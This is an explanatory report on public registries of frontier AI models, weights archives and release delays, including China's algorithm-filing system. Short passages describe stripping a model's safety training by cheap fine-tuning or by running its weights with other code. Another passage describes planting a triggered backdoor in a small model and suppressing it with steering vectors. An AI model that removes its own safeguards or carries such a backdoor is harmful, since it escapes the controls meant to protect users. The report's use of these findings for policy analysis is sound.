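# Public registries of advanced AI models and the effects of delaying public release

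## What a model registry is and what a release delay is

A model registry is an official record of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the companies that develop them. Governments already keep such records for medicines, chemicals and nuclear materials, and a few have begun to keep them for AI. Proposals for what the record would hold range from a confidential list of developers and test results to a store of the models themselves, which would open to the public after a set time.

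A store of that kind depends on a release delay, which is the time between a model's completion or registration and public access to it, set by a rule or by the developer's choice. Supporters hope that a delay gives people time to prepare for a dangerous capability before everyone has it. That depends on whom the delay slows and whether another model of similar ability appears in the meantime.

Registries mostly concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a US policy institute, describes the term as a moving benchmark. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because a better one has appeared.

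### What a model consists of

An AI model of this type is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm compares the model's outputs with examples and adjusts the strengths after each mistake. The resulting numbers, called weights, are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, take up about 810 gigabytes, going by figures in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), and fit on a consumer hard drive.

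To run a model, someone who holds its weights also needs its architecture (the code that specifies the layers and how they connect) and inference code, which feeds a question through the weights and turns the resulting numbers into an answer. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, examined what each part of a model lets its holder do. For trained weights their answer was "alone, nothing", but with the architecture anyone can run or adapt the model with very little computing. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) notes that a competent programmer can usually rewrite the code, though very small differences sometimes determine whether the model works properly. An official store would therefore be more useful if it also held the original code. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) suggests that this would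 include the steps that prepare inputs and clean up outputs, the outside software libraries, and whatever else a stranger would need to reproduce the developer's published test scores.

Anyone who can run a model's weights can also alter them. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new data, changes a model's behaviour for a tiny fraction of the original training cost and can remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. Other safeguards are in the inference code, as Seger and colleagues point out, and a person can avoid them by running the weights with different code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through harmless-looking changes that standard tests often missed.

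Rebuilding a model from scratch takes much more: the training code, the training data, a great deal of computing power and the engineers' know-how, some of which nobody has written down. These are commercially sensitive in a different way from the weights, because the weights give a rival only the current model, while the training code and the developer's tuned settings show it how to build a better next one for the same money. So it matters whether "the model" in a proposal means something that runs or everything that went into making it.

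The last item is the system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It only lets people read about the model. "Model card" is an older name, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that in practice companies use the two labels for much the same document. The contents vary. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. A registry that only collected the cards developers already write would have the same gaps.

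Developers release these parts in different combinations. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Many people call such models "open source", but Özcan and colleagues think the term overstates how open they are, since the training data and often much of the code stay private. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's service and never hold the weights. The most important difference here is how much control the developer keeps after release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer of a closed model can update the safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a user or shut the whole system down. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

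### Registry, archive, licence and evaluation

People often confuse registries, weights archives, licences and evaluations. A registry records that a model exists, who made it and some facts about it, but need not hold the model itself. A weights archive is a registry that also stores copies of the weights and the code needed to run them. Developers fill it by deposit, which means handing a copy of a work to an official keeper. A licence is permission, which an authority can refuse. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

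In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue that a registry should be kept separate from licences and mandatory safety standards. They reason that AI safety tests were still too immature to give a licensing authority much sound basis for granting or refusing licences, but that a government can usefully collect facts before it knows what to do about them. They accept that a registry might later support a licensing scheme, which some developers fear.

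Real schemes can be hard to classify. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a US bill under which developers of the largest models would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The purpose is evaluation, although the requirement resembles an archive, and an evaluator does not need to keep the weights after the test.

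There is a sharper dispute over when a test becomes a licence. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for showing models to the government early, and it states that the relevant section authorises no mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress argues that a licence emerged anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general launch of its next model at the government's request. It is only an inference that OpenAI complied out of fear, but the sequence of events gives reason to doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice.

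Registries, licences and evaluations differ in what happens when a model is found to have a serious problem. Under a pure registry, the developer reports the problem and releases the model anyway. Under a licence, the release is stopped. An evaluation identifies the problem, but any consequence depends on a separate rule, which may not exist.

### The choices behind any registry

The usual criterion for which models enter a registry is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because developers know it in advance and it roughly tracks ability. McKernon and colleagues suggest 10^26 operations as one threshold, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models that specialise in dangerous fields such as biological weapons. They chose compute and similar measures as proxies because reliable tests of capability are lacking. But training methods improve, so the same number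 of operations produces a better model each year. A fixed threshold gradually stops marking the frontier, and a dangerous model may eventually fall below it.

Deciding what counts as one model is also harder than it looks. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as a family of eight models and grew to at least fifty variants. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers file once for a family, then file again in full when a new version exceeds the old ones by, for example, 20% in size, compute or data. This is an administrative detail if the registry only lists models, but if a rule makes weights public some months after registration, it determines which version's registration begins the delay.

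Developers may have to file only a company name and a contact, or also the model's size, the origin of its training data, test results and security measures. A registry could also require the weights. With each addition, officials learn more about the model, but thieves have more reason to break into the registry.

Registering a model early, before or during training, gives officials the most warning and covers harms that can happen before release, such as theft of the weights. But early filings contain guesses, and many would concern experiments that never lead to a release. McKernon and colleagues propose registration before public deployment, when the details are more certain. That rule would give officials no warning about models that a company uses only internally.

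A public registry lets researchers, customers and journalists check what companies claim. McKernon and colleagues nevertheless favour keeping entries confidential at first, with a public page where anyone can look up whether a model is registered. They worry that test results could show criminals which models are worth misusing and for what, and that details of compute and design could spur rivals to race.

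Finally, a registry needs a way to deal with developers who do not file. One option is to fine them, usually a share of turnover so that the penalty is significant even for large companies. McKernon and colleagues think a stronger measure would be to forbid businesses to use unregistered models, which would take away the developers' market. Filing then becomes a condition of sale, so even a plain registry works somewhat like a licensing system, though officials could not reject a model for being dangerous. The ban should work well on phone makers and software firms, but much less well on private individuals who download unregistered weights from abroad.

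### Four dates in the release of one model

"Delay" is ambiguous because a model does not reach everyone at once. Suppose a developer finishes and registers a model called Alder on 1 January. Access then widens in four steps.

| Date | Who gains access | What they can do | Time since completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government date: 1 February | Official testers | Test the model in confidence | 1 month |
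| Partner date: 1 March | Selected users, such as security firms and hospitals | Use it through the developer's service | 2 months |
| Customer date: 1 April | Anyone who pays | Use it through the service, with filters and monitoring | 3 months |
| Download date: 1 April of the next year | Anyone at all | Run, copy and alter the weights without supervision | 15 months |

Alder's release delay is three months if public access means access to the service, and fifteen months if it means access to the weights. An argument for or against "a delay" is close to meaningless unless it is clear which date counts as the release, because a month's wait for paying customers and a year's wait for downloaders place different burdens on different people.

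The early part of the timeline resembles current American practice. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access up to 30 days before a developer's planned release to other trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes such a launch, in which the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, then opened the model to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the general launch would follow on 9 July, which would put the customer date thirteen days after the partner date. GPT-5.6 has no download date because it is a closed model. A developer of open-weight models, by contrast, can let all the public dates fall on the same day.

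A government can also undo the customer date, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. It cannot undo the download date.

Two of the claimed benefits of delay are periods in this timeline. The first is a defender-first window, when people who repair software or protect hospitals and power grids can use the model before the public can. March is such a window if Alder's selected users are these defenders. The second is the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. If official testers find in February that Alder can break into well-guarded networks, the buffer starts then. It lasts until April for attackers who can get past the developer's filters, and could last until the download date for other attackers.

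It could also end sooner, because other models could match Alder. Suppose a rival publishes an open-weight model of equal ability on 1 November, seven months after the customer date. Those seven months are the catch-up lag, which is the time it takes, with no rule requiring release, for the best open-weight model to match what a closed model could already do. (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites estimates of six months to a year.) A rule that withholds Alder's weights for another five months would still restrict Alder, but it would barely restrict the capability. The rival model is a substitute, meaning another route to a comparable capability. A stolen copy of Alder or a model trained on Alder's answers would also be a substitute.

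With a weights archive, the developer would also deposit a copy of the weights early, perhaps on 1 January, and the keeper would hold it until the download date. The deposit would not give the public access, but from that day there would be a second copy to guard, in a second building.

### From access to effective use

None of the four dates marks when people can first do something new. Diffusion, the spread of a capability through society, requires people to get access to a model and then use it effectively. Solaiman and colleagues similarly distinguish between a model that is available and one that is accessible, and they attribute the gap to resources, ease of use and how well the model suits the task.

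A model can be expensive to run even when its weights are public. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, even with the weights compressed to half their original size. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needed about $256,000 of processors. These prices are from early 2025 and change constantly. Users can avoid them by renting machines by the hour, paying a company that hosts the model, or using a smaller model that imitates the large one and runs on a personal computer. For someone with no technical training, a good chat window may matter more than any of this.

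A release rule directly delays only access to a model, and how long it delays use depends on what people do while they wait. A laboratory might need four months to obtain hardware and learn to work with a model like Alder. If the weights had come out with the service on 1 April, the laboratory would have been at work by 1 August. Under the twelve-month wait, it can buy the hardware and practise on older models in the meantime, then start the day the weights appear, so its work is delayed by eight months. A group that cannot prepare in advance is delayed by the full twelve. A well-funded group with idle machines and expert staff is also delayed by nearly twelve, because it could have started almost immediately, unless it finds a substitute. Well-funded groups are probably the most likely to find one.

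Most of the disagreement about registries and delays is about what the record should hold, what current laws require developers to file, whether compulsory registers and deposits in other fields have achieved their founders' aims, and whether anyone could build an archive of weights and protect it from theft. The rest of that disagreement is about whom a rule would slow if it delayed Alder's customer date or its download date, by how much, and what everyone else would lose because of the delay.

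## The proposals, from a confidential list to an archive of weights

The most limited design is a list that only officials can read. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) proposed one in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building.

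Under their plan, the developer of any model somewhat more capable than GPT-4 would describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, perhaps in the US Commerce Department. The office would keep the description confidential. Hadfield and colleagues state that neither the models nor the training data would go to the registry. The plan sets no safety standards. It relies on a ban on deploying or using an unregistered model, which would apply to customers as well as developers.

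The ban on using unregistered models makes the list stricter than it looks. The minimum penalty for an inadequate or deceptive filing is removal from the register, so officials could take a model off the market for a bad filing, though not for being dangerous.

Hadfield and colleagues also expect registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, because refusing such a light requirement would invite scrutiny. This seems right for a company that sells access to a large model, but it is less convincing for someone who trains one in secret, since officials can't notice a missing registration unless they already know the model exists.

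At the time, the EU's draft AI Act would have put details of such models in a public database. Hadfield and colleagues preferred confidential disclosure, so that developers could protect trade secrets, and left open whether governments should publish more later.

### A fuller filing, mostly secret

Hadfield also co-wrote the 2024 report by McKernon and colleagues, which works out much the same idea in detail. The report keeps the confidential list and the ban on unregistered models, and specifies what a developer would file. A model would have to be registered if it met the compute thresholds, was trained on at least 10^14 tokens (words or fragments of words), or had at least 10^12 parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active while it runs.

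| Subject | What the developer files | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Owners, revenue and major clients, unless the government wants them |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or source code | Nothing specified |
| Size and compute | Total and active parameters; operations used in training and later fine-tuning, within 10% | Nothing specified |
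| Training data | Amount, within 5%, and types, such as text, images or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, departures from standard designs | Anything detailed enough to let a rival copy it |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and the name of any cloud provider | Locations and detailed inventories |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, private data and source code | Nothing specified |
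| Tests | Methods and results of the tests the developer ran | Any duty to run a particular test |
| Use and monitoring | Main purposes, other uses found in development, and what the developer watches for after release | Direct monitoring by the government |

McKernon and colleagues omitted these details deliberately. They wanted the registry to collect only information that serves its purposes, and they expected that requiring developers to disclose their data sources, for example, would provoke enough resistance to delay or prevent the registry.

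The rule on tests is the weakest in the table. Developers must report their test results but need not test anything, so a company that tests carefully has to disclose more of its model's faults to officials than one that doesn't. McKernon and colleagues accepted this because they thought the tests available in 2024 were too immature to require, and they would make testing compulsory as better tests appear.

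Developers would file an entry before giving the public access to a model, whether through a service or a download, and would then confirm or correct it twice a year. The US Commerce Department had just drafted a rule for quarterly reports. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reporting would keep developers under constant pressure without giving officials much more information about safety, and that yearly updates would become outdated. But if a developer discovered a dangerous ability the day after confirming an entry, the register might not include it for nearly six months, unless a separate rule on incidents applied.

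Enforcement would rely on customers. A business would have to look up any model above the thresholds on the public search page or face a fine, much as an American employer checks that a new worker may legally work. The government would then need fewer inspectors. Developers could also display a digital certificate like the one behind the padlock in a web browser. But customers cannot see the confidential figures that determine whether a model needs registering. In practice, the customer would probably rely on a written guarantee from the developer, which McKernon and colleagues expect large clients to demand.

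The secondary tool is to fine developers, either a share of turnover or a fixed daily sum. McKernon and colleagues don't set a rate, but they cite precedents. EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and the drug company Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009, about 4.6% of its turnover, for promoting medicines for unapproved uses.

Some of their reasons for secrecy concern harm. Test results could guide criminals, and a public entry could help saboteurs find data centres or thieves find employees with access to the weights. Other reasons concern getting a registry set up at all. A confidential registry needs less legal vetting, meets less opposition from developers and attracts less public scrutiny, so a government can build it faster.

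The arguments from harm justify hiding certain fields, but it is hard to see how they justify hiding nearly the whole entry. Nobody could do much damage with a model's stated purpose, its licence or a link to documents that are already public. The precedents that McKernon and colleagues cite include the US drug regulator, which publishes basic facts about each medicine but protects the proprietary details, and the EU's chemicals register, which does something similar. Near-total secrecy therefore seems to be mainly a matter of political convenience. It also keeps outsiders from catching false filings, a drawback that McKernon and colleagues say little about. However, they propose this level of confidentiality only as a starting point.

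McKernon and colleagues cite the risk of break-ins as one reason not to collect detailed hardware data. They point to 2015, when hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. The same risk is a much stronger reason not to collect model weights.

### A small public model in place of the large one

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments make every developer of a frontier model publish a small version of it, called an analog. This would give the public a model to run without requiring release of the original. The analog would have a similar architecture and between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters. The developer would train it on the same data and then refine it by distillation, which means training it to imitate the original's outputs. Anyone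 could download the analog one to three months after the original's launch, along with a model card, a general description of the data, and the training scripts or equivalent documentation. The delay would give the developer time to check that the analog does not help people extract or misuse the original's abilities.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. This includes $70,053 for training it from scratch, $12,290 for distillation, $8,603 for safety training and $1,813 for three years of hosting.

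This estimate looks too low for what they propose. It budgets 5,700 processor-hours for the main training run, but the rule would require the same training data as the large model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. On the 16 trillion tokens that McKernon and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 8 billion parameters would need nearly 8 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly half a million processor-hours at realistic speeds, and more than $6 million at the price Upadhyay and colleagues use. An analog at the 5% ceiling could be larger still. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford the mandate, but it would cost nearer 1% or 2% of that sum than 0.1%.

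The claim that safety findings on small models carry over to large ones matters more. Upadhyay and colleagues base it mainly on two sets of experiments with steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Oozeer and colleagues planted a hidden bad behaviour, set off by a trigger, in a model of half a billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. They translated the vector for use in two other models, of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. Lee and colleagues moved seven vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters into one of 8 billion, where they worked about as well as vectors made for that model.

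These are real transfers, but the largest spans an eightfold difference in size. The proposed rule allows an analog to be between 20 and 200 times smaller than the original, so neither experiment tests the gap that matters. Lee and colleagues did find strong similarities between models of 1 and 70 billion parameters, but only in how they represent individual tokens as numbers, which is some way short of showing that a safety method works on both. (Oozeer is also one of the authors of the proposal, which is no reason to doubt the result but is a reason to want someone else to repeat it.)

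However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them grows with model size. Measuring this difference on a smaller analog would therefore underestimate it for the original. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only at full scale and that research on transfer is young, which is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that findings transfer reliably.

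Their other example is Meta's Llama series, which more than 60 peer-reviewed studies have used to develop safety tools. These studies show that researchers will work with small open models if they can get them. But Llama models are not smaller versions of a hidden larger model, so the studies provide little evidence about whether an analog would reveal the faults of its original.

If the two models are alike enough for a defence to carry over from the analog to the large model, an attack perfected on the analog may well carry over too. An analog seems most useful for letting researchers without access to a frontier model develop methods and look for problems that come from the shared data. Officials would still need to test the large model itself to find out whether it is safe.

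### Deposit now, open later

Nobody appears to have published a detailed scheme in which developers deposit the full weights of frontier models with an archive that makes them public after a fixed term or when the models are retired. There are only requests and partial ideas.

The requests come mostly from users who have lost a model they relied on, or expect to. When a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it. *AI model history is being lost*, a blog essay on vale.rocks, notes that companies keep old models running mainly to avoid inconveniencing customers. A Change.org petition, *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models by Open-Sourcing GPT-4o and GPT-5.1*, asks the company to release the final versions of both models under a permissive licence. Another, *Join the Movement to Open Sourcing Older AI Models*, suggests releasing models in phases, with older ones made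 public while the newest stay proprietary.

A user of OpenAI's forum gave the fullest reasons for release in *Request: Open-source text-davinci-003 weights*. OpenAI had already replaced that model with better ones when it withdrew it in January 2024, so the model earned nothing. It was also among the first large models that a company trained on human feedback, which makes it historically valuable. The user concluded that release would carry no competitive risk, but an old model can reveal methods that its developer still uses in new ones. Still, a model clearly loses commercial value once its successors arrive, and it keeps its value to historians.

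Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, but not to release them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available as the reason for retiring them, and lists the limits on research among the drawbacks. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. The promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that others take over the weights if the company ends, and hold them until release is safe. His suggestion is only about a sentence long, but nothing else published seems to come closer to proposing a public archive.

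Olle Häggström argues instead, in *On model weight preservation*, that it might be reckless to keep a model's weights at all if the model turned out to have an extremely dangerous ability. People keep discovering new abilities in a model for months after its launch. An archive would therefore need rules for destroying a deposit as well as opening it.

The strongest version one can build from these parts would work roughly like this for Alder, the invented model with a customer date of 1 April. When the developer registers Alder on 1 January, it deposits the weights, architecture, inference code and system card, but keeps the more sensitive training code and data. The deposit is encrypted, and the body that stores it does not hold the key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a more ambitious form, in which the chips themselves encrypt the weights during training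 and an oversight body decides whether to grant a key. Ordinary encryption after training would be enough for an archive meant only to seal the official copy.

The term runs from the customer date, which is public. The developer will not postpone that date just to delay the opening, because it wants the revenue. Retirement could bring the opening forward but should not be the only trigger, since a developer could keep an old model nominally on sale forever. A model that a company used only internally would have no customer date, so the scheme would need another rule for it.

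Some researchers could still use the weights while they remain sealed. Özcan and colleagues suggest downloads for credentialed researchers, patterned on medical databases such as UK Biobank, and sandboxes where people can experiment with a model without obtaining its weights.

Shortly before the term ends, officials test Alder again. They would have to attack its safeguards as a hostile user would, by fine-tuning it for harm. Tse and colleagues recommend such worst-case tests before any open release, along with a comparison to what people can already get elsewhere. The rival's open-weight model is already public, so opening the archive would add little danger. If Alder passes, the keeper publishes the weights. Otherwise, the keeper publishes as much of the reasons as it safely can and sets a new date.

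Any choice of term involves a tradeoff between the safety of the release and its value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the catch-up lag for open-weight models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If the term is longer than that, an equal open-weight model will usually exist by the time the archive opens, so release will be fairly safe but will give most users nothing new. The main exceptions are people who need that particular model, such as historians, researchers who want to repeat an old experiment, and customers who built their work around it. A shorter term makes the release both more valuable and more dangerous, because an equal open-weight model may not yet exist.

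The second test is meant to answer an objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which opposes any advance commitment to release weights regardless of the risk. Release is irreversible, and a date chosen a year ahead cannot take account of what people learn about the model in the meantime. But if officials can postpone the opening, neither researchers nor developers can plan around it. Officials would also have good reason to postpone, because they would take the blame for a disaster after a release, while hardly anyone would blame them for research that never happened. The strongest version therefore makes opening the default and requires officials to justify each extension.

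A smaller problem is that the deposited copy would become outdated. If the keeper published the copy from 1 January, that copy would still contain every fault the developer had since fixed in its own service, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that users of downloaded weights may never install a fix. So developers would have to deposit each repaired version, even if the change was too small to require a full new filing under the rules McKernon and colleagues propose.

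### Opening at once, or never

Brooks, in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), opposes delaying the release of open models. He argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Brooks saw companies settling into a practice of keeping their most advanced models closed while releasing weaker ones openly. OpenAI had published an open-weight model two days before launching the stronger, closed GPT-5, and Meta had delayed its largest open model. Some researchers wanted rules that would require such a gap.

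Brooks argues that the case for restriction rests on speculative estimates, and that confidence in an estimate should count as well as the size of the harm. After a model's release, banks can still block payments, software firms can repair flaws, and sellers of synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. Brooks's political concern is a "digital feudalism" in which everyone rents capable AI from a few firms and cannot inspect, adapt or control it. Developers with access to weights had by then shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

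The evidence behind this argument is weaker now. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. By November 2026 Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its leading models, had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 until it finished its safety checks, because of the risk of misuse. The point about other defences is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon has to obtain materials, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. An attacker who breaks into computer networks needs little besides a computer, so there is no obvious supplier who could refuse.

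The political part does not depend on how dangerous the models are, and it is harder to answer. Because the frontier keeps moving, a fixed delay on every model would always keep open models the same distance behind. A hospital that must run its own model to protect its patients' records would always be using last year's model.

But publishing weights does not by itself end dependence, because many people lack the means to run them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank, notes that no AI system had yet gained formal recognition under the international standard for digital public goods.

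Brooks accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a public institute and write down their reasons for going ahead. These checks would also take time, but the disagreement with the archive's supporters is about a delay that applies to every model, whatever the tests find.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would never release the weights of the most capable models for public download. They propose three tiers of AI systems. Models for learning could be fully open, while models for research and development would carry conditions that tighten as the models become more capable. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, through controlled access, with their use recorded. An independent evaluation body would assess a model's capability, autonomy,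 field of use, and declared purpose and safety record, and assign its tier according to the most worrying of these.

Toh and Jain argue chiefly that a developer loses control of a model by publishing it, and that publication undermines earlier tests because the version people end up using is not the one that passed. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.

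Whether a model stays restricted permanently depends on how the top tier is defined. If the tier covers models "at or near the frontier", a model drops out of it as better ones appear, and something like a delayed release could follow. If it covers models "able to give serious help with a biological weapon", the model stays there however old it gets. Toh and Jain use both ideas but say that tests for dangerous abilities should count most in setting the boundary, which would mean that a dangerous model is never released because of its age alone. Özcan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more reluctantly. They ask whether some models will eventually fall outside every safe tier of openness, and accept that keeping them from most of the world may be the safest course.

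Tse and colleagues, writing for Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, offer a reason why the answer for a single model could change. They recommend full release for models in a green zone, restricted or staged release for those in a yellow zone, and suspension for those in a red zone. The zone depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it and the setting in which people use it, all weighed against society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Because that capacity can grow, a model that could break into many hospital networks might belong in the red zone now and in the yellow zone once the hospitals have repaired their software, even though the model has not changed.

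This gives a delay a purpose beyond letting time pass, and it suggests that an archive should open when defences are ready, not simply when a term ends. It would also make the term harder to predict, since someone would have to measure how ready the defences are. Tse and colleagues recommend judging this overall rather than testing each factor separately. Z.AI gave security partners access to GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through a service, and released the weights last. Z.AI staff co-wrote the framework, so this is a company describing its own release, but it does show that a developer of open-weight models can stage a release without a law requiring it.

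The table lists what each design would require. The sealed archive is the design assembled above, and the petitioners want the release at retirement.

| Design | What the developer hands over | Who gets it | When | What happens to the full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential list (Hadfield and colleagues) | Description of size, training and known capabilities | Government office | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Stay with the developer |
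| Detailed registry (McKernon and colleagues) | The filing described above | Approved officials; the public can check only that a model is registered | Before public access, then twice-yearly updates | Stay with the developer |
| Analog model (Upadhyay and colleagues) | A miniature with 0.5–5% of the parameters | Anyone | 1–3 months after launch | Stay with the developer |
| Release at retirement | Final version of the weights | Anyone | When the service ends | Become public |
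| Sealed archive | Weights, code to run them, system card | The keeper and vetted researchers, then anyone | Deposit at registration; new tests before the term ends | Become public unless officials justify an extension |
| Openness by default (Brooks, in AI Frontiers) | Outside test results, if the government requires them | A public institute | Before release, with no fixed wait | Public if the developer chooses, barring an unacceptable risk |
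| Risk zones (Tse and colleagues) | Weights, at a pace that depends on the risk | Anyone for green; selected users first for yellow | After tests for misuse | Public, staged or suspended |
| Access tiers (Toh and Jain) | Declared purpose and evidence of safety | An independent evaluation body | When the body assigns a tier | Never on public download in the top tier |

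## Registration and reporting rules for AI now in force

Governments collect documents from AI developers, but no law now in force appears to make developers hand over a frontier model's weights for safekeeping. China has the longest list of AI services, though its regulators built it mainly to control what those services tell the public. The European Union and California require reporting specifically on frontier models, but their rules are too new to have much of a record.

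### China's filing system

Chinese regulators have long used *beian*, a procedure for putting something on record with the authorities. In 2021 they began extending it to algorithms, and the first binding rules took effect on 1 March 2022. These covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Later rules added AI-generated images, video and voices, and then chatbots and other generative AI.

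Article 24 of the 2022 *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives a provider ten working days after starting a service to file. The filing includes the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. Officials then have thirty working days to issue a filing number or, if the papers are incomplete, to refuse one and explain why. The provider must report any change within ten working days and display its number on its website or app. These duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which the rules do not define.

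On paper, the Chinese filing is a notice that a company submits after launch, and officials check only that it is complete. In practice it is much stricter and comes close to a licence. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) used official documents and published entries to compare the Chinese system with Britain's register of government algorithms. It found that Chinese regulators treat filing as a condition of entering the market and apply it to every AI service open to the public, including services that run on foreign models. A company that has not filed may be unable to launch, and some app stores now refuse new apps that have no filing number. Developers of large models also go through rounds of consultation and testing with the regulator's local offices, for which Pi and colleagues could find no explicit legal basis.

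A company's filing includes its business licence, proof that the person responsible for the algorithm works there, technical details, the number of monthly users and its measures to protect young people. The self-assessment follows one of several templates, depending on the type of algorithm. For a large model, the company also submits the service agreement, the rules that human workers followed when labelling the training data, a list of blocked keywords and the sets of questions it used for testing. A set of Chinese safety requirements translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for two such question banks, one to test what a model generates and another to test what it refuses to answer.

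Pi and colleagues do not mention model weights among these materials. Officials can use a keyword list and a bank of refusal questions to judge whether a chatbot will avoid forbidden subjects, but they learn little about whether the model could help someone break into a power company's network. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group that reviewed the early registries, concluded that China's was mainly a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. The 2025 national safety standard has broader requirements, including audits of training data and risk management after launch, but Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can verify everything they receive.

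*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, gives the latest count. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing. Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration with local offices, for products that call a model someone else has already filed. The September and October additions were 133 and 224. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by 497 in ten months, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025.

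The older list of algorithms is even longer. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. About three-quarters of these organisations had registered only one algorithm, while Tencent had registered the most, with 33. Few of the entries can be frontier models, since the list ranges from algorithms that rank videos to systems that assign delivery drivers.

The public sees only each algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. The regulator releases these entries in batches, as Word documents, with no way to search across them. Pi and colleagues think the list is still informative in bulk, because it shows who is building what kind of service and where the industry is growing. It is much less useful for spotting an important model. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model drew worldwide attention in January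 2025, first appeared in the June 2024 batch, seven months earlier. That entry showed that DeepSeek had an algorithm, but not how important it would become.

A provider that fails to file, or files false papers, risks a fine of only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000) in serious cases. The city of Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. Most companies must care far more about the subsidy and about losing access to the market than about the fine.

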